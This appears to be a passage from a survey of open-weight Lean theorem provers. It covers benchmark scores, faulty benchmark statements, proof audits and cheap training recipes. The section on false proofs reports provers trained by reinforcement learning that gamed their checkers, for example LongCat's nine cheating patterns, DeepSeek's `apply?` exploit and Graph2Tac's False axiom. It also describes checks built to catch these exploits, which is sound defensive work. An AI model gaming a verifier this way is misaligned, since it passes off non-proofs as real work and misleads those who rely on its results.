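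- Write theorems with contradictory hypotheses and a conclusion that is easy to prove without them, then see which route the model takes.
- Read the reasoning that precedes the proofs, to see whether the model notices that `1 / 4` is 0 before it chooses a strategy.

Without settling that question, developers can find many vacuous successes by replacing a solved theorem's conclusion with `False` and rerunning the same proof. The `omega` proof of `find_x` still works, so that theorem is vacuous. A longer proof may fail only because it mentions the old conclusion, in which case developers can fall back on DeepSeek-Prover V1's `False` filter. Only solved problems need the test, so it adds little work on a benchmark.

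A vacuous proof helps repair a benchmark only if someone notices it. Zhu read DeepSeek's proof, but nobody reads the millions of proofs in a training run, where a vacuous proof earns the reward. One remedy is to have the model report bad statements. In one prompt for *LongCat-Flash-Prover*, the model must end its answer by declaring the theorem provable or unprovable. The model can then report a false statement, but it would need a third label for a vacuous theorem, which is provable.

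### False proofs reported by other teams

Other teams have also trained provers that passed a check without a real proof. The LongCat team's prover learned to write Lean code that compiled and earned the reward without properly proving the given theorem. The team compared the prover's output with the original problems and found nine patterns of cheating, whereas the known false proofs from DeepSeek-Prover-V2 all relied on the same bug.

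LongCat's tasks are harder to check for cheating than plain proof writing. The model may add its own lemmas, and in a sketch it may leave them unproved as long as the main theorem itself contains no `sorry`. A checker therefore can't reject every file that produces a `sorry` warning or has extra code before the theorem.

To solve this, the team added a check of the code's structure to Lean's own check. A small parser turns the problem and the submitted proof into syntax trees, and a program strictly compares the trees for consistency. This can catch a submission that compiles but has changed the problem, and it needs far less computation than replaying the proof through the kernel.

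This kind of check has limits, however, because a syntax tree represents the code before Lean has interpreted it. If a file redefines the plus sign, as in Rute's example, the theorem's syntax tree stays the same, so the checker also has to inspect the code before the theorem. A syntax tree also won't show a `sorry` that the elaborator inserts later, so the pipeline still needs a reliable check of the finished proof.

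Other gaps, such as NanoProof's skipped kernel check, have let false proofs through. In the discussion of Ren and colleagues' model, Rute recalled that Graph2Tac, an earlier prover for the proof assistant Coq, had run into an axiom of `False` that its team had neglected to exclude.

These cases show that provers trained by reinforcement learning can exploit loopholes that increase their reward, even in quite different systems. Ammanamanchi and colleagues go too far, however, in concluding that such provers will find and exploit any loophole of this kind. DeepSeek-Prover-V1.5 apparently never used the `apply?` bug, although its check probably had the same gap. Training can reinforce an exploit only after the model happens to write it, so a model may never use a gap that its successor exploits during training.

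## How far do the published results show which ingredients work?

Between 2024 and 2026, the share of miniF2F problems that open-weight provers solve in 32 attempts rose from about 50% to more than 90%. These scores measure how good each finished system is, but they are much weaker evidence about which parts of its training made it good, because nearly everything changes from one system to the next.

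The table compares the main systems on the miniF2F test problems and on PutnamBench, with attempts per problem in brackets. Most of the figures up to August 2025 come from a comparison by Lin and colleagues, and the rest from each system's developers. The DeepSeek-Prover-V2 results are from runs with reasoning.

| System | miniF2F, 32 attempts | miniF2F, other budgets | PutnamBench solved |
|---|---|---|---|
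| DeepSeek-Prover-V1.5, 7B | 50.0% | 60.2% (102,400) | – |
| Goedel-Prover, 7B | 57.6% | 62.7% (3,200) | 7 (512) |
| STP, 7B | – | 61.2% (128), 67.6% (25,600) | 8 (3,200) |
| Kimina-Prover Preview, 72B | 68.9% | 80.7% (8,192) | 10 (192), by the 7B version |
| DeepSeek-Prover-V2, 7B | 75.6% | 82.0% (8,192) | 11 (1,024) |
| DeepSeek-Prover-V2, 671B | 82.4% | 88.9% (8,192) | 22 (32), 47 (1,024) |
| Kimina-Prover-72B | 84.0% | 87.7% (1,024) | – |
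| Goedel-Prover-V2, 8B | 84.6% | 90.2% (8,192) | – |
| Goedel-Prover-V2, 32B | 88.1% | 92.2% (8,192) | 43 (32) |
| the same, with correction | 90.4% | 92.6% (1,024) | 57 (32), 86 (184) |
| LongCat-Flash-Prover, whole proofs | 84.4% | – | 4.9% (32) |
| the same, with Lean calls and lemmas | 93.9% | 97.1% (72) | 28.9% (32), 41.5% (118) |
| Leanstral 1.5 | – | 100% | 587 (8, of up to 4 million tokens) |
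| NanoProof, 1B | – | 50.8% (16) | not tested |

### Why a gap between two rows isn't the effect of a recipe

Some models' scores in the table are too close to rank, such as those of Kimina-Prover-72B and the 8B Goedel-Prover-V2. One miniF2F problem is worth 0.4 percentage points, and Lin and colleagues report error margins of 0.6 to 0.8 points at 32 attempts.

The larger gaps have too many possible causes to attribute to any one ingredient. Goedel-Prover-V2 started from Qwen3, a newer base model than earlier provers used. It was also trained on proofs that DeepSeek-Prover-V2 generated, so its 88.1% includes whatever DeepSeek's recipe contributed. The first Goedel-Prover was similarly trained on proofs from DeepSeek-Prover-V1.5.

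Attempts have also become much longer. DeepSeek-Prover-V1.5 wrote at most 2,048 tokens per proof during reinforcement learning, while Goedel-Prover-V2 can use up to 30,000 in testing, or 40,000 with correction. Papers can also miscopy the number of attempts. *Seed-Prover 1.5* lists Goedel-Prover-V2's 86 PutnamBench solutions under 64 attempts, but Lin and colleagues report 184 attempts.

Most of these teams tested on Lean 4.9, but LongCat's team used 4.15 and NanoProof's used 4.27. A prover can therefore score lower because it was trained on an older or newer version of the library than the test uses.

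Papers also use different versions of the same benchmark. Ammanamanchi and colleagues list five widely used versions of miniF2F and note that papers often don't specify the version. They ran automatic checkers on several versions and counted the faults the checkers could prove, for example by finding a counterexample or a contradiction in the hypotheses.

| Version of miniF2F | Problems | Proven faults |
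|---|---|---|
| Kaiyu Yang's Lean 4 port, early | 488 | 13 |
| Kaiyu Yang's Lean 4 port, later | 488 | 6 |
| miniF2F-v2, each of two variants | 488 | 8 |
| Kimina team's, test half only | 244 | 1 |
| Harmonic's | 485 | 0 |

Thirteen faults in 488 problems could move a score by two or three points. miniF2F-v2 still had eight faults after a detailed human audit. The checkers find only mechanical faults, so a version in which they find none may still have statements easier than the original problems.

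Ammanamanchi and colleagues corrected 20 faulty statements from four datasets to see how such faults affect scores. DeepSeek-Prover-V2-7B and an 8B Kimina prover had solved none of the originals, which were all unprovable, but solved three and two of the corrected versions, respectively. Repairs lowered scores on the undergraduate benchmark ProofNet, where some translations were weaker than the textbook exercise. A benchmark can contain both kinds of error, and their effects on its score can partly cancel out.

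PutnamBench has also kept changing. Lin and colleagues counted 644 problems, and there are now 672. The closed system described in Logical Intelligence's *Aleph prover* (2026) found 28 formal statements that didn't match the original problems, and the maintainers accepted all 28 corrections. Older provers may have spent attempts on theorems that nobody could prove. *PutnamBench* (Tsoukalas, Lee and colleagues, 2024) reports that about 60% of Putnam problems ask for an answer as well as a proof. Testers can either put the answer in the statement or make the prover find it, which is harder.

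Kripner and Straka point out that nobody outside the companies can check whether a base model saw the test problems in pre-training. Leang and colleagues partly address this with MiniF2F-ALF, a version of the 244 test problems with altered statements, numbers and variables. A prover that had memorised solutions should do worse on the altered problems.

### Other tests give a different order

Goedel-Prover-V2 leads in competition mathematics but not outside it, which is evidence against its recipe simply being the best of 2025. *A Minimal Agent for Automated Theorem Proving* (2026) collects results on LeanCat and on FATE, three problem sets of increasing difficulty that run up to and beyond PhD qualifying exams.

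| Prover | FATE-M, 64 attempts | FATE-H, 64 | FATE-X, 64 | LeanCat, 32 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-Prover-V2 | 62.7% | 3.0% | 0% | 9.0% |
| Goedel-Prover-V2 | 48.7% | 2.0% | 0% | 5.0% |
| Kimina-Prover | 36.0% | 2.0% | 0% | 2.0% |

DeepSeek's model leads by 14 points on FATE-M, although Goedel-Prover-V2 beats it on miniF2F and PutnamBench. One possible reason is that Lin and colleagues generated many training problems for Goedel-Prover-V2 as variants of existing ones, which may have suited it particularly to competition problems. In the forum thread *Discussion* (Davis, 2025), Huỳnh Trần Khanh reported that Goedel-Prover-V2 rarely succeeded on a list of geometry theorems rewritten in terms of real numbers, and concluded that miniF2F wasn't representative even of school mathematics. This is only one person's list, but the result is consistent with those on FATE.

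*Benchmarking Testing in Automated Theorem Proving* (Kim, Han and Hwang, 2026) compares 18 models on the same test, which removes many of the confounds above. Each model reads a description of a theorem from a real Lean project and writes both the formal statement and the proof. The researchers then replace the original theorem with the model's version and recompile the later theorems that depend on it. DeepSeek-Prover-V2-7B passed on 30.0% of the problems, Goedel-Prover-V2 on 24.5% (8B) and 31.0% (32B), and an 8B Kimina prover on 23.4%. The 7B DeepSeek model is again ahead of the 8B Goedel model, even though the Goedel model beats it by nine points on miniF2F.

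Kim and colleagues conclude that specialised provers do worse than general models of similar size, but their figures support this only weakly. The general model Llama-3.1-8B scored 24.8%, well below the 7B DeepSeek prover. The test also requires provers to write statements, which most of them were never trained to do.

### Which ingredients have the best support

There are few controlled comparisons for Lean provers, meaning experiments that change one thing and keep the rest the same. The table orders the ingredients by how strong the evidence is that they help, not by how much they help.

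| Ingredient | Best comparison | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Reading Lean's messages while proving | Goedel-Prover-V2 with and without the messages; LongCat with Lean calls counted in the budget | Doesn't isolate the effect of training on messages |
| Expert iteration | The same searches with and without retraining | The cleanest control is from 2022 and covers generated inequalities |
| Splitting theorems while proving | LongCat with and without lemmas at the same budget; Hilbert with different depths of splitting | Needs a good planner |
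| Reasoning before the proof | DeepSeek-Prover-V2 with and without reasoning at equal tokens | The two modes had different training |
| Reinforcement learning on pass or fail | The same model before and after, in several projects | Small gains, and no "before" score for the largest runs |
| Invented conjectures, scores for single tactics, weight averaging | One team's own runs for each | Gains of a few points at most, without replication |
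| Training on subgoals, easier and harder problem variants, a reward for keeping to the plan | No run in Lean without them | Effect unknown |

Lean's messages come first because the Goedel experiment removed nothing else, and LongCat's results show a gain in a different system.

Reinforcement learning is in the middle of the table, even though most of these teams advertise it. Five teams have published a total of seven pairs of miniF2F scores at 32 attempts, each for the same model before and after training on a pass/fail reward. The scores changed by −0.2, 0.4, 1.6, 1.7, 1.8, 3.0 and 3.2 points, with a median of 1.7 points, or four problems. Such small gains explain very little of the 38-point rise between DeepSeek-Prover-V1.5 and the 32B Goedel-Prover-V2.

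Those were mostly modest runs on existing provers, though, and longer ones may do more. The best evidence is from a closed system. In *Seed-Prover 1.5*, ByteDance trained a model that calls Lean, a search tool and Python as it works. Over more than 1,000 steps, its success rate on the training problems rose from about 50% to nearly 90%. It also solved more of a set of 200 PutnamBench problems and came to use about ten tool calls per attempt instead of 15. The finished model solved 359 of 660 PutnamBench problems, against 331 for the company's earlier system, which used more compute. ByteDance reported the best-performing version from the run and apparently used the 200 problems to help choose it. Because those problems are among the 660, this may inflate the final figure slightly, but it can't account for the steady rise during training.

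Li and colleagues' repair system improved Goedel-Prover-V2-32B's results on ProofNet, PutnamBench and a set of Olympiad problems by more than half. It solved 110 PutnamBench problems, compared with 86 for the original model in its correction mode. The improvement comes from the extra training and the guided search together.

### The ProofGate audit

All these comparisons assume that the counted proofs are real. Yang, Satarla and Marripalapu, in *ProofGate*, presented at the conference ICML in 2026, audited the proofs that three teams had released. Their pipeline runs four checks:

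- It inspects the axioms behind each proof at the level of the kernel.
- It searches the text for banned tactics.
- It looks for counterexamples by trying the negated statement.
- It scores how closely the formal statement matches the problem in words.

The audit checked 438 miniF2F proofs by DeepSeek-Prover-V2, from both halves of the benchmark, and 197 by Kimina, from the test half. None contained `sorry`, and all 635 passed when the audit allowed axioms that trust Lean's compiler. When it disallowed those axioms, all 438 DeepSeek proofs still passed, but 11 of Kimina's failed because they use `native_decide`. Without those 11, Kimina's score would fall from 80.7% to 76.2%.

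Yang and colleagues attribute the 197 proofs (80.7% of the 244 problems) to Kimina-Prover-72B, but the proofs probably came from the older Kimina-Prover Preview, which solved exactly that many with 8,192 attempts.

DeepSeek first published 439 proofs and later withdrew the false one that relied on `apply?`, so its perfect audit result applies only to the remaining 438. The audit doesn't establish how often the model produced false proofs in training, or whether the 7B model's 13 extra PutnamBench solutions were real.

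The fourth check flagged 15.2% of DeepSeek's miniF2F test items as misaligned, or about 33 of 217. It uses a similarity score from a language model that compares texts, so a flagged item isn't necessarily wrong. Yang and colleagues note that the rate is within 1.2 points of the rate human experts found in other work, but two methods can agree on a rate and still flag different problems. A text comparison could also easily miss a fault like the rounded exponent in `mathd_algebra_275`.

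The files released as Goedel-Prover-V2's miniF2F proofs contained the benchmark's statements with `sorry` in place of each proof, so there were no proofs to audit. The reported score of 92.2% may still be correct, but nobody can confirm it without running the model again.

### What outsiders can reproduce

Anyone can recheck a score in hours if the proofs are published. Reservoir, Lean's package index, lists the branch of SafeVerify for rechecking DeepSeek's miniF2F proofs on Lean 4.9.

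Outsiders who have only the weights must generate the proofs themselves. For DeepSeek's 671B model, making 32 attempts at each miniF2F test problem means generating 7,808 proofs and about 53 million tokens, which a university group could manage. The 88.9% result took 8,192 attempts per problem, which is about two million proofs and some 13 billion tokens.

Repeating the training with one ingredient left out requires the data, the code and enough computing power, not just the proofs and weights. Lin and colleagues announced the release of code and data along with Goedel-Prover-V2, but repeating their recipe would still mean starting from Qwen3 and the outputs of a 671B-parameter teacher model.

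NanoProof, which Kripner and Straka released in October 2026, avoids both. Its training has three stages:

1. The model learns from 10 billion tokens of text about mathematics and code.
2. It trains on 258,000 single proof steps from Mathlib. Each comes with the proof state and the depth of the proof that remains.
3. It searches for proofs of about 97,000 machine-translated statements and trains on those it finds, mixed with some of the Mathlib steps.

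In the third stage, the reward for a finished proof is the negative of its tree's depth rather than a pass or fail, which favours short proofs that split into independent branches. The program focuses on theorems at the edge of the prover's ability by giving less weight to those that the model always or never proves. It also removes unnecessary tactics before storing a proof, and in one run it could shorten 59% of the proofs with more than one tactic.

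The first two stages took 16 hours on four A100 GPUs, and the third took 45 hours on four AMD accelerators. Kripner and Straka estimate the total, including the final test, at 3.8 × 10²⁰ operations. That is about a seventh of the figure for ABEL, an earlier closed prover of the same type, and less than a ten-thousandth of the figure for Google DeepMind's AlphaProof. The ratios are rough because they convert hardware hours to operations by assuming theoretical peak speed. The total also excludes the computation used to translate the 97,000 statements, which came already translated from the Kimina team's NuminaMath-LEAN collection.

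NanoProof solved 50.8% of the miniF2F test problems with 16 searches each, about the same as DeepSeek-Prover-V1.5 did with 32 attempts in 2024. Kripner and Straka didn't test it on PutnamBench, which they consider too hard for it. They ran the reinforcement learning three times, which is rare in this field, and the validation scores fell between 51.2% and 51.6%, so luck in training matters little, at least for this prover.

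Their paper has only one ablation, in which forcing the model to vary the first token of its tactics raised the validation score by two points when the search was short. The open recipe therefore doesn't yet show which ingredients work either, but each reinforcement learning run takes under 200 accelerator-hours, which is little enough for other groups to run more ablations. Their findings might not carry over to a 32B model that reasons at length.

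### Where open-weight provers stood at the end of 2026

The best open-weight prover solves most of PutnamBench, but closed systems and general-purpose models have finished it or nearly so.

| Date | System | Type | PutnamBench solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| August 2025 | Goedel-Prover-V2 | Open weights | 86 of 644 |
| December 2025 | Hilbert | Gemini with an open-weight prover | 462 of 660 |
| December 2025 | Aleph | Closed | 637 of 672 |
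| March 2026 | LongCat-Flash-Prover | Open weights | 41.5% |
| July 2026 | Leanstral 1.5 | Open weights | 587 of 672 |
| August 2026 | Aleph | Closed | 672 of 672 |
| October 2026 | EasyProver | General model from Anthropic | 669 of 672 |

Logical Intelligence's *Aleph prover* (2025) lists Hilbert's 462 solved problems as the previous best on the public leaderboard, where Aleph took first place that December. By 25 August 2026, Aleph had solved every problem and was first again. The full set cost $49,714, with an average of $74 per problem and a maximum of $1,469. Leanstral 1.5 costs about $4 per problem, so the open-weight model is far cheaper on the problems it can solve, though Aleph's average includes the 85 that Leanstral couldn't solve.

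General-purpose models overtook most specialised provers during the same period. In December 2025, G-Research's *The Three Horsemen* reported 213 PutnamBench proofs from an ordinary coding agent, more than twice Goedel-Prover-V2's total. The agent in *A Minimal Agent for Automated Theorem Proving* runs Claude Opus 4.5 for up to 50 rounds with no training on proofs. On every benchmark tested, it beat all the provers that work without tools. It also works with any version of Lean, whereas the trained provers depend on the version they were trained on. *LEAP* (Kung, Song and colleagues, 2026) presents a framework to help general-purpose models turn sound informal reasoning into Lean.

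By October 2026 such models hardly needed help. Vals AI's *ProofBench* (2026) has 100 private problems at advanced undergraduate and graduate level. According to Epoch AI, models may search Mathlib and run code over up to 40 turns. Four models had proved all 100 problems by 29 October, including Claude Sonnet 5.5 at $0.56 per problem. Systems still differ on harder tests. On Lean's own leaderboard of difficult formalisation problems, the closed Axiom Prover ranked first in September 2026, with 264 solved.
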